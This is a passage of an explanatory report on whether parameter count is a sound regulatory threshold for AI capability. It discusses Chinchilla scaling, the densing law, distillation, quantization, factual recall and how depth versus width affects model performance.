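The fairest way to test the proxy is to compare models of several sizes from one family, all built the same way. Allen-Zhu and Li cite the example of Meta's LLaMA models, where the 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.9% on a set of questions about world knowledge and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 63.6%. The larger model therefore made about 29% fewer mistakes.

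The model with ten times the parameters scored only 1.3 times as high, but Allen-Zhu and Li warn against treating such a result as evidence that storage doesn't grow in proportion to size. For instance, if a quiz consisted largely of well-known facts, a large model's score would barely reflect the obscure facts that fill its extra capacity. These models are also old, and the gap between sizes could be wider or narrower in a current family.

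Even a comparison within one model family doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count. Developers have often trained every size on the same amount of text, so training compute rises with parameters. Wei and colleagues found that their performance curves had much the same shape whether plotted against parameters or compute. Such evidence supports a compute threshold just as well as a parameter threshold.

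More recently, *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tested how accurately 19 dense models could predict the next word in famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and combined the results into one score per model. The score accounted for about 95% of the variation in the models' sizes. The fit is this close partly because practically every developer's training data include *Alice* many times over, which removes most of the usual differences in data. The result shows that size predicts recall very well when models are trained on the same text. It doesn't show whether size predicts skill at chemistry or hacking equally well, and developers' data on those subjects are likely to differ much more.

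### Why the number suits a rule-maker

A parameter count would be attractive to regulators even if it tracked capability only roughly, because a developer knows it before training begins and can tell whether a rule will apply. Test scores are available only after the developer has paid to train the model.

The count is also exact. Once a rule has settled what to include, two engineers with the same model will get the same number, whereas a benchmark score can change with the wording of the questions or the marking method. The count also takes almost no effort to report. McKernon and colleagues want their proposed register to rely mainly on information that developers already have, and developers already know their models' parameter counts.

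Finally, as Nikolić points out, parameter count largely determines how much memory and computation a developer needs to serve a model, and therefore the model's price and speed. At two bytes per parameter, which is a common format, GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes, and each token requires about 350 billion FLOP. A threshold at that size would not affect most hobbyists and small companies, because they couldn't afford to run such a model anyway. The one-billion figure in the EU recital and several American bills lacks this advantage, because a model of that size needs about two gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

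### What the proxy assumes

Size is a fair guide to capability when five other things are roughly equal:

- Dense design. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of parameters, so the total overstates the computation. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models of this kind with 32 blocks that used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token. They stored nearly as much per parameter as dense models, but Allen-Zhu and Li note that such models often perform worse than dense ones with the same total.
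- Comparable data. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of junk text with one part of useful text, their models stored about 20 times less useful knowledge, at 100 exposures per fact. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two, with no change in size.
- Comparable shape. A rough match seems to be enough for loss, since Kaplan and colleagues found that varying depth and width at a fixed count changed it by only a few percent over a wide range.
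- Comparable training method. In one experiment that Wei and colleagues describe, training on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. Another team soon got the benefit from smaller models with a different architecture.
- Comparable computation per answer. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- and five-digit numbers when it had to answer directly. Wei and colleagues also cite a model with 40 million parameters, less than a four-thousandth of that size, that got better at eight-digit addition once researchers had trained it to write out the intermediate steps.

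## How can a smaller model match a larger one?

A smaller model can match a larger one mainly by training on more text. Developers trained GPT-3 and other large models of its time on too little text for their size, so a much smaller model could outperform them. Developers have since improved their data too, and they often use large models to help train small ones. Parameter count has therefore become a poor guide to reasoning and exam performance across models of different ages, though it is still a good guide to how many obscure facts a model knows.

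### Chinchilla and Gopher

Training compute grows with parameters times tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can halve the model's parameter count and double the training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues looked for the best split between parameters and data in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla study after the model it produced. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters.

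They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they trained each size for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size within each. The loss was high for the smallest models, which had too few parameters, and for the largest, which had seen too little text, with a clear minimum in between. They then fitted one formula to all the results:

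loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the added loss from limited parameters, and the third is the added loss from limited training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

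All three methods led to roughly the same recommendation, to increase model size and training data in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Kaplan's use of one learning-rate schedule (the plan for making smaller adjustments as training continues) for every run. The schedule suited long runs, so short runs performed worse than they could have.

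The methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It has as many layers as Gopher but half the width. The table applies the formula to both models. Its last row uses corrected constants that other researchers published later.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
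|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss that no model can avoid (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for limited parameters | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Predicted loss, corrected constants | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Gopher's limited training data adds nearly five times as much to its loss as its limited parameter count does, so making it larger would hardly have helped. By the published constants, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's.

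Chinchilla's test results matched the prediction. It scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3, which has 2.5 times Chinchilla's parameters. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four. It even answered more factual questions from memory, 35.5% of one set compared with Gopher's 28.2%. This is strong evidence that a model can outperform one with four times as many parameters, but it comes from a single pair of large models. Chinchilla also had a better training algorithm and a slightly different mix of data, so the extra text may not explain all of the improvement.

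The formula needed repair. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results by reading the colours of the dots in a published chart, and found that the published constants fitted them badly. The fitting software had stopped too early, as the Chinchilla team confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had also inflated the data penalty by about 13%. The corrected formula is

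loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The corrected formula still supports the practical advice. It puts the best ratio at about 20 training tokens per parameter, in line with Chinchilla itself and the other two methods, whereas the faulty fit had implied about 70. But Chinchilla's predicted lead over Gopher falls by about half, from 0.057 to 0.026. The corrected formula also implies that a model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla, which the faulty fit had ruled out at any size. That model would need about 2.2 trillion parameters, 31 times as many as Chinchilla has.

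These figures are rough because the corrected constants are uncertain and a better formula may replace this one. In *Skaling* (2026), an alternative formula predicted losses more accurately than Chinchilla's in most tests.

### Training past the optimum

A ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards, which developers also care about. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a smaller model saves money on every answer.

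Suppose a developer wants to match Chinchilla's loss with a model half the size. By the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take about 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, but each token processed in use would take 70 billion fewer FLOP. These savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. Ten million users processing 10,000 tokens a day each would reach that total in under a month.

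This trade has a limit, because by the same formula no model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could match Chinchilla's loss, however long it trained. The limit applies only to the kind of text and model design that Hoffmann and colleagues used, and better data or a better design can lower it.

Developers now train models on far more data per parameter than the Chinchilla optimum. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters in models with downloadable weights has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, or around 400 tokens per parameter. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and Besiroglu and colleagues did their work there.) The table adds individual models. Its LLaMA figures come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* data,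 and its Phi-3 figures come from the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a list of open-weight models last updated in February 2026. The final row is one of the European Commission's worked examples.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
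| LLaMA-65B | 65 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
| Phi-3 medium | 14 billion | 4.8 trillion | 343 |
| Commission's example | 600 million | 36 trillion | 60,000 |

Because these ratios differ so much, two models of the same size can have had very different amounts of training. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally takes 20 billion tokens and about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The Commission's guidelines associate a billion parameters with 10²³ FLOP, about 800 times as much. A model of that size would need to train on about 17 trillion tokens to use that much compute.

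### The densing law

Developers have also learned to get more out of each parameter. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly. They define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size, where effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test scores. A model with 4 billion parameters that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model therefore has a density of 3.

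The researchers couldn't train a reference model of every size, so they estimated effective size indirectly. First they trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a formula much like Chinchilla's, which predicts loss on worked answers to test questions from model size and amount of training data. Then they used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve that relates this loss to test scores. To find a model's effective size, they used the curve to convert its score to a loss, and the formula to convert that loss to the size of a reference model, assuming it was trained on one trillion tokens.

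Sun Maosong's team applied the method to 29 open models, using MMLU and four tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density among available models doubled about every 3.3 months. Density was below 0.1 for Meta's first LLaMA models in February 2023 and about 3 for the best small models of 2024. One 2.4-billion-parameter model roughly matched a 7-billion-parameter model released four months earlier. The version in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

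A doubling every 3.5 months is a factor of about 11 a year. A threshold set at 10 billion parameters to catch a certain level of capability would have to fall to about 0.9 billion after one year to catch the same level. No legislature could amend a statute fast enough to keep up.

There are good reasons to doubt the exact rate, though. The trend follows the densest models at each date, and most models are less dense. Longer training also explains part of the trend, because the method compares every model with a reference trained on one trillion tokens, and training on more than that can raise a model's measured density. LLaMA was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to more and better data. They concede that the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models, and that some developers tune their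 models to the tests or train on text that contains the answers. Xiao's team also develops the MiniCPM models, which supplied the reference data and one of the highest densities.

But Epoch AI found a similar trend without using a reference curve. Models small enough to fit in the memory of a consumer graphics card match the best models of any size within a year or less.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a 2026 preprint by Bojie Li, compares open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and estimates how much scores rose each month for models of the same size.

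| Test | Content | Models | Gain per month at a fixed size, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |
| Li's own test | Facts, from famous to obscure | 100 | 0.13 |

On Li's test, the densing law implies a gain of 1.29 points a month. The measured gain is about a tenth of that and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models of a given size have become much better at answering science questions that require reasoning, but they can recall hardly any more facts.

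Li's claim that this falsifies the densing law is too strong, because Xiao and colleagues never tested the recall of obscure facts and fitted their trend only to the densest models. His test also favours larger models, because he ranked the questions with six models of increasing size and dropped any that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. That makes the SimpleQA result valuable, since other researchers wrote that test, but it covers only ten models.

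### Is size a "red herring"?

Gupta and colleagues conclude from evidence like this that size is the wrong thing to regulate. Their main example is image segmentation, marking which part of a picture belongs to which object. In the RefCOCO test, a model receives a picture and a phrase describing one object in it, and has to mark that object. The score is the area where the model's region and the correct one overlap, as a percentage of the total area they cover together.

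UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7. Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. The smaller model therefore won by 8.3 points with about an eighteenth of the parameters. (The caption of their chart puts the gap at 9.4 points, which doesn't match.)

UniLSeg, however, is specialized for segmentation, while PaliGemma is a general model for pictures and text. A chess program can beat a chatbot at chess even though it can't write a letter. To show that size is a poor guide to generality, Gupta and colleagues would have to show the smaller model matching the larger one across many different tasks. The EU recital uses a billion parameters as a sign of generality, and that threshold would correctly classify PaliGemma as general and UniLSeg as specialized.

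The example is a stronger objection to rules about dangerous capabilities. A small model could be a serious problem even if it is good at only one harmful task. Gupta and colleagues list targeting objects as one use of segmentation. Biden's order would have excluded any such specialized model because of its size.

They have better evidence on generality in a chart of MMLU scores, which shows that larger open models don't always beat smaller ones. But a proxy can be useful without being right every time. Among the 30 open models for which Li collected MMLU scores, size alone accounted for about 70% of the variation. On GPQA Diamond, where small models have improved fastest, it accounted for 52%. Size is therefore relevant to capability, but it predicts scores too loosely for a regulator to rely on it when a model is anywhere near a threshold.

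Gupta and colleagues accept that size still matters to some extent. They suggest that a model first has to become fluent, which means learning the form of its output, such as the grammar of a language, and that extra parameters help most at this stage. Once it is fluent, better data do more to make its answers correct. If they are right, each kind of task has a minimum model size, and a rule could safely ignore any model below it. They offer this as a hypothesis and give no figures for the minimum.

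### Distillation, pruning and lower precision

A developer who already has a large model can use it to make a smaller or cheaper one. In distillation, a small model (the student) trains on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). In ordinary training, the text shows only which token came next, such as "cup" after "She poured the tea into a". A teacher also gives some probability to "mug" and almost none to "cloud", so the student gets more information from each token.

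Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind cite DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train. Meta distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Developers can also train the student on text written by a stronger model, as Microsoft did for phi-4 with text from GPT-4o. In each case, the parameter count covers only the student and doesn't show that a larger model was involved.

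Pruning means removing the parameters that seem to matter least. If engineers delete whole layers or whole rows of a matrix, the count falls. If they only set scattered entries to zero, the zeros may stay in the file, and the count falls only if a rule says to leave them out. None of the legal texts described earlier deals with this. In a related method, engineers leave out most of the entries from the start of training. Gupta and colleagues report that one version cut the parameters of several image classifiers by 68% on average without reducing their accuracy. (They also report that it cut training compute by 200%, which is impossible.)

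Shrinking a language model usually makes it less capable for its size. Xiao and colleagues studied five models made from larger ones by distillation, in some cases after pruning. Four had a lower density than the original, meaning that their effective size had shrunk proportionally more than their parameter count. The exception was Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, distilled from a 27-billion-parameter model. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the other four had too little training after compression.

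Their finding is compatible with DistilBERT's 97% because test scores rise slowly with size. A model can lose nearly half its parameters and score only a few points lower, even if the compression is inefficient.

Quantization lowers the precision of each stored parameter without changing the parameter count. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters would take up 280 gigabytes at 32 bits per parameter, 140 at 16 bits and 35 at 4 bits, which is small enough for a well-equipped desktop computer. The effect on capability depends on how far the developer lowers the precision. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models lost no stored knowledge at 8 bits per parameter, but at 4 bits the amount of knowledge stored fell from about 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. A parameter threshold would treat all these versions as the same size, although they differ in how much knowledge they store and in who can afford to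 run them.

### What small models still lack

Small models are weakest at recalling facts, especially obscure ones. Li's test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Many ask what year a museum, bridge or football club was founded, and others ask for a little-known computer scientist's research field. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, a tenfold increase in size raised scores by about 16 percentage points, and size accounted for 91% of the variation.

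The gap between small and large models depends on how obscure the fact is. On the easiest questions, a tenfold increase in size added only about 7 points, because even small models answered most of them correctly. At the fourth difficulty level, the same increase added about 30 points. At the third level, some models with under a billion parameters scored close to zero, while the best of the largest models scored 97%.

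Li's explanation is that skills, unlike arbitrary facts, can be compressed. A model that has learned to add doesn't need to store every sum, but it can't use a rule to work out the year a particular museum opened.

Chinchilla recalls more than the larger Gopher, but Gopher had seen so little text for its size that it probably fell far short of what it could store. Developers now train models on more tokens per parameter, so storage capacity is more likely to limit what they remember. Longer training has therefore probably made size a better guide to what a model remembers, although it has made size a worse guide to how well a model reasons.

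A small model can make up for much of its poor memory for facts by looking things up. Gupta and colleagues cite a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, trained to answer questions from retrieved documents, that did better than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 easily beats the ordinary version of the same Llama model. A poor memory therefore matters most when a model has no access to documents or when a search wouldn't find the fact it needs.

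## Does it matter whether parameters go into depth or width?

For models of the same size, the split between depth and width matters little unless the developer chooses an extreme shape. Over a wide range of shapes, the loss changes by only a few percent. Task scores are more sensitive to shape, and in several experiments the best-scoring models were deeper than the loss alone would suggest. Very deep, narrow models do worse, though this may be partly because they are harder to train. Differences in training data have a much larger effect than differences in shape.

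### A near-tie on loss

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether a model's shape affects its loss by fixing the number of parameters outside the embeddings and varying depth and width together. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 layers of width 1,600. By the usual formula, these models have 1.32 billion and 1.47 billion parameters in their layers, and the researchers corrected for such small differences.

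"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that performance depends only very weakly on a model's shape. That is fair when sizes range over six orders of magnitude, as they did in the paper, but a 3% difference in loss between shapes isn't trivial. Loss falls so slowly with size that, by the paper's own scaling laws, reducing it by 3% would take nearly 50% more parameters or about 37% more text. A poor choice of shape can therefore waste about a third of a model's parameters, which matters to a regulator only if the model is close to a threshold.

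The near-tie between shapes also depends on leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. When Kaplan and colleagues included them, models with few layers looked much worse than deeper models with the same total. When they excluded them, models with 2 to 207 layers followed nearly the same trend, except at extreme ratios of depth to width. A model with 2 layers of width 128 has about 0.4 million parameters in its layers and 6.4 million in its embedding matrix, so the total greatly overstates the size of the part that processes the text. A law that counts total parameters will therefore make shape look more important than it is, especially for small models.

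### Deeper models do better on tasks

Kaplan and colleagues measured only loss, but Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) also measured performance on tasks in *Scale Efficiently*. They trained more than 200 models with 5 million to 30 billion parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 17 language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. Their models were based on Google's T5, which has one stack of layers to process the input and another to generate the output, so a "24-layer" model has 24 layers in each stack.

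Loss again depended on size and hardly on shape, but task scores did depend on shape. The table compares four standard T5 models with deeper alternatives. The score is an average over three groups of tasks.

| Model | Layers per stack | Parameters | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12 | 223 million | 1.752 | 79.2 |
| Deeper alternative | 24 | 193 million | 1.783 | 79.9 |
| Large | 24 | 738 million | 1.605 | 82.9 |
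| Deeper alternative | 36 | 621 million | 1.626 | 82.9 |
| XL | 24 | 2.9 billion | 1.487 | 84.4 |
| Deeper alternative | 36 | 1.1 billion | 1.564 | 85.3 |
| XXL | 24 | 11.3 billion | 1.430 | 85.2 |
| Deeper alternative | 32 | 3.8 billion | 1.500 | 85.4 |

In each pair, the deeper model has fewer parameters and a higher loss, but it scores at least as well. A 10-billion-parameter threshold like the one in Vermont's H.341 would have covered XXL but not the 3.8-billion-parameter model that matched it.

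The last pair makes depth look better than it is, because XXL is unusually narrow for its size. Its width is only 1,024, the same as Large's, and its designers put the extra parameters inside the attention and feed-forward steps. Each layer therefore has to compress the results of very large calculations into just 1,024 numbers. In *Which Transformer architecture fits my data?*, Wies, Levine and colleagues (2021) estimate that a wider version of the 11-billion-parameter T5 could have performed as well with roughly half the parameters, and they say a later version of T5 fixed the problem. In the fairer Base and Large comparisons, the deeper models save only 13% to 16% of the parameters.

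Tay and colleagues found their best shapes by trying many and keeping those that did well, which tends to exaggerate an advantage. To guard against this, they tested the 24-layer alternative to Base on 12 further tasks. It beat Base on seven, tied on four and lost on one, and most of the gaps were less than a point. They accept that a tiny model is unlikely to beat a very large one, whatever its shape.

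Depth also helped in models small enough to run on a phone. For *MobileLLM*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained 19 models at Meta, nine with about 125 million parameters and ten with about 350 million. Earlier models of the smaller size usually had 12 layers, but those with 30 or 42 layers did better on most tests of commonsense reasoning. The advantage was clearer on factual questions and reading comprehension.

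On average, the deeper models seem to have reasoned only slightly better. A 12-layer version scored 43.9 and a 30-layer version with 135 million parameters scored 44.8, on tests where guessing would score about 35. Some of that gain may not come from depth. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and separate matrices for input and output, a model of width 768 needs 49 million parameters for embeddings, while one of width 512 needs 33 million. If both models have 125 million parameters in total, the narrower one has 16 million more for its layers, about 13% of the total.

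In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly the gains from added depth run out. They built three families of models, with 41 million, 134 million and 374 million parameters. Within each family, they kept the width the same and shrank the feed-forward steps to make room for extra layers.

The lowest loss came at 5, 12 and 24 layers respectively. Single-layer models were far worse, with losses 0.46 to 0.69 higher than the best in their family, but most of the improvement came from the first few extra layers. Past the best depth, loss rose slowly. By then, the list of numbers inside each feed-forward step was shorter than the token's own list, so the step had to discard information. The rise therefore comes from making the feed-forward step too small and doesn't show that depth itself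 is harmful.

Petty and colleagues also tested whether models could combine familiar words and structures in new ways. For example, a model might have to interpret "hedgehog" as the object of a sentence after seeing it only as the subject. Deeper models did better at this. On one such test, greater depth helped up to about six layers even when the researchers compared versions with equal loss, which is good evidence that loss doesn't reflect all of the benefit of depth. But on three of the four tasks, performance levelled off between two and six layers, and even the deepest models failed on new sentence structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than any in training.

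The most recent comparison in favour of depth is in *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the video platform Bilibili. The team trained a 36-layer model and a wider 9-layer model, each with 1.01 billion parameters outside the embeddings. Both took the same compute to train, and the deeper model consistently scored higher on an average of six exam and reasoning tests, so the team chose 36 layers for its 1.9-billion-parameter model. The team acknowledges that it doesn't know where the benefit stops, and with only two models it can't tell whether 18 layers would have done as well.

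### Can more layers make a model worse?

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, argue that developers have made their models much too deep. They trained 30 models, which they say range from 17 million to 7 billion parameters, although the smallest one they list has 27 million. At a width of 512, loss fell as they added layers until it reached 3.435 at 16 layers. It then rose to 3.468 at 24 layers, even though that model had 25% more parameters, and was 3.441 at 32 layers.

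If this result holds generally, adding parameters can make a model worse. That is a deeper problem for parameter thresholds than the previous comparisons, which show that two models of equal size can differ. But the drop is only about 1%, and the partial recovery at 32 layers suggests that some of it may be noise.

Fahim and Karim then varied the shape of larger models while keeping their size roughly constant. The table gives the loss for each depth.

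| Approximate size | Loss at each depth |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12 layers: 2.847; 24 layers: 2.821; 48 layers: 2.839; 64 layers: 2.897; 80 layers: 2.978 |
| 3 billion | 16 layers: 2.553; 24 layers: 2.534; 40 layers: 2.519; 56 layers: 2.585; 72 layers: 2.681 |
| 7 billion | 32 layers: 2.298; 64 layers: 2.417 |

Most of these results agree with Kaplan and colleagues. At a billion parameters, loss varies by less than 1% between 12 and 48 layers and rises noticeably only with more layers. Depth made a larger difference at 7 billion parameters, where the 64-layer model's loss was higher by 0.12 nats (the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms), or about 5%. By Kaplan's size law, removing nearly half the parameters would raise loss by the same amount.

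The two models weren't quite the same size. In most places, the paper gives 6.86 billion parameters for the 32-layer model and 6.38 billion for the 64-layer one. Elsewhere it gives 6.92 billion and 7.08 billion, which would make the deeper model larger. The arithmetic supports the first pair. With 64 layers of width 2,816 and two embedding matrices, the deeper model has 6.37 billion parameters. Even at the slightly greater width the paper gives in the second version, it would have only 6.73 billion.

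The deeper model was therefore about 7% smaller, but by Kaplan's size law that difference should raise the loss by only about 0.01 nats, less than an eighth of the gap.

Training difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation. Fahim and Karim trained every model with the same peak learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, but deep and shallow models may need different rates. In their trials on a 16-layer model, a learning rate of 0.0003 gave a loss of 3.05, while 0.0001 gave 3.11 and 0.0006 gave 3.15. An unsuitable learning rate could therefore account for much of a 0.12-nat gap.

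They also trained each model only once, with the same random seed. Their margins of error come from fluctuations near the end of that run, so they don't show how much the loss would vary between training runs. They didn't use any of the techniques other researchers have developed to stabilise very deep models, and they concede that these techniques might raise the harmful depth.

Their explanation is that the training signal fades during the backward pass. They report that it weakens exponentially from the last layer to the first, and faster in narrow models. The earliest layers of a deep, narrow model would then learn slowly, and their parameters would be wasted.

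This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The signal was measured after 1,000 training steps, when the learning rate was only halfway through its planned 2,000-step rise. The training also used AdamW, an algorithm that rescales each parameter's adjustments by the typical size of its recent signals, so a weak signal doesn't necessarily mean slow learning.

Their boldest claim is that GPT-3 is about four times too deep. It rests on the formula

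greatest useful depth ≈ 2.43 × ln(width),

which gives 23 layers at GPT-3's width of 12,288, compared with its actual 96. But the same formula gives 19 layers for their best 3-billion-parameter model, which has 40. They also report that a different formula, in which the length over which the signal fades grows as width to the power 0.44, fits their measurements far better. If useful depth grows at that rate from 15 layers at width 512, the limit for GPT-3 would be about 62 layers. It would still be too deep, but by a factor of about 1.6. Since they tested nothing above 7 billion parameters, neither figure is reliable.

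### A theory of useful depth

Levine and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, had already proposed a theoretical reason why useful depth should grow with width. They used a measure called separation rank to study how richly a stack of attention layers can combine information from two halves of a passage. A function has a separation rank of 1 if it can be computed by processing each half separately and multiplying the results. Functions that require a sum of many such products have a higher rank and can capture more complicated dependencies between the halves.

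According to a summary by Wies and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, adding layers raises the separation rank much faster than adding width does until the depth reaches about log₃(width). Above that depth, the two are about equally effective, because the width limits how much further layers can add. Tripling the width raises the threshold by only one layer, so a developer scaling up a model should put most of the new parameters into width.

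The thresholds are too low to use as design rules. They come to about 6 layers at width 768 and 9 at GPT-3's width, far fewer than developers use. Levine and colleagues' theory covers a simplified transformer with no feed-forward steps, so it is a better guide to how the useful depth grows with width than to the right number of layers. Past the threshold, they expect an extra layer to help about as much as extra width, whereas Fahim and Karim expect it to do damage.

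Wies and colleagues found that the best shape also depends on the vocabulary. If a model has only 256 possible tokens, its embedding matrix can't make full use of a width of 768, and adding depth helps more than adding width. They confirmed this with models that read text in very small units. The deeper ones did better, but the advantage disappeared when the vocabulary was larger than the width, as it is in ordinary language models. This may explain why developers of image models, which often have small vocabularies, have sometimes preferred much deeper designs. A regulator couldn't use one formula to correct a parameter count for shape, because the best shape for a given size varies.

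### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared different depths. Li and colleagues compared 9 layers with 36, and Liu and colleagues at Meta compared 12 with 30 or more. Fahim and Karim's strongest evidence comes from models with 56 to 80 layers. At a billion parameters, they too found that 24 and 48 layers were both slightly better than 12, so their results give no reason to expect a 9-layer model to beat a 36-layer one. The experiments could cover different parts of a single curve that falls steeply over the first few layers, stays nearly flat over many more and then rises.

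The best depth also increases with model size, from 5 layers at 41 million parameters in Petty's experiments to 40 layers at 3 billion in Fahim and Karim's. Advice to use 30 layers could therefore suit some models but not others.

The results still conflict at around 125 million parameters, where Petty's experiments had the lowest loss with 12 layers, but Liu and colleagues got better task scores with 30 or more. The choice of measure probably explains much of this. Tay and colleagues measured both, and their deeper models had higher losses but did at least as well on tasks. This may be because some tasks require several successive steps, while the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easier to predict. Fahim and Karim didn't test their models on tasks, so their 64-layer model may do better in practice than its loss suggests.

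The researchers also mean different things by "narrower", so their experiments don't all test the same trade-off, even when they hold the parameter count fixed. Kaplan and colleagues, like Fahim and Karim, shortened the list of numbers that represents each token. Petty and colleagues kept that list the same length and shrank only the feed-forward steps, which eventually became a bottleneck. In two of Tay's four pairs, the deeper model has the same width as the standard one and differs only inside its layers.

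Speed explains the rest of the disagreement, at least over practical advice. Each layer has to wait for the previous one to finish, so extra chips can't run a deep model's layers at the same time for the same token, but they can split the work of a wide layer much more easily. Petty and colleagues found that the time per training step grew almost in proportion to depth at a fixed parameter count. They recommend shallower models than usual because these are much faster and perform only slightly worse. Tay and colleagues recommend deeper ones because they compare models of similar quality. Their 16-layer alternative to Base scored slightly lower, but it had 40% fewer parameters and ran about 40% faster.

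Both recommendations can be right. A phone maker has good reason to choose depth because phones have limited memory, while a company that needs quick replies may accept more parameters in exchange for fewer layers. The second company's model would be closer to a legal threshold without being more capable.

### Shape compared with training data

Bilibili's report also shows that training data can matter much more than a model's shape. Li and colleagues released two versions of their 1.9-billion-parameter model with the same shape and training schedule. They added instruction data, such as questions with answers, to only one, towards the end of its training. That version averaged 64.9 on the six tests, and the other averaged 50.6.

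A more tightly controlled test started from the same partly trained model and made instruction data 7% of the text in the final phase. The average score rose by nearly nine points, from 49.5 to 58.3. Greater depth added about one point in Meta's small models and less than one in each of Tay's four pairs. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a modest change in data can have about ten times the effect of a sensible change in shape.

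Some of the nine points may come from familiarity with the test format. Li and colleagues say that instruction data inflates benchmark scores, and one of the six scores fell when they added it.

Comparing losses avoids that problem and shows a similar gap between the effects of training data and depth. For a model with a billion parameters, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that going from 20 training tokens per parameter to 400, roughly the change in open models since Chinchilla, lowers the loss by 0.24. In Fahim and Karim's experiments at the same size, the losses at the best and worst depths between 12 and 48 layers differed by only 0.026.

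Developers also vary shape much less than they vary data. The ratio of width to depth is 128 for GPT-3 and Mistral 7B, 102 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and 156 for PaLM, according to the dimensions that Fahim and Karim list. Bilibili's model is relatively deep, with a ratio of 57. All five ratios fall between those of the two models in Kaplan's near-tie, 33 and 715, a range in which shape changed the loss by only a few percent.

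## Can more computation steps stand in for more parameters?

Extra computation steps can make up for a lack of parameters on problems where each step needs the result of the one before, such as long calculations. They don't supply facts the model never stored. People can add steps by running a model's layers more than once, by having it write out its reasoning before answering, or by giving it tools and several attempts. None of this changes the parameter count, so two people can get very different performance from the same model.

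### Problems that need steps in sequence

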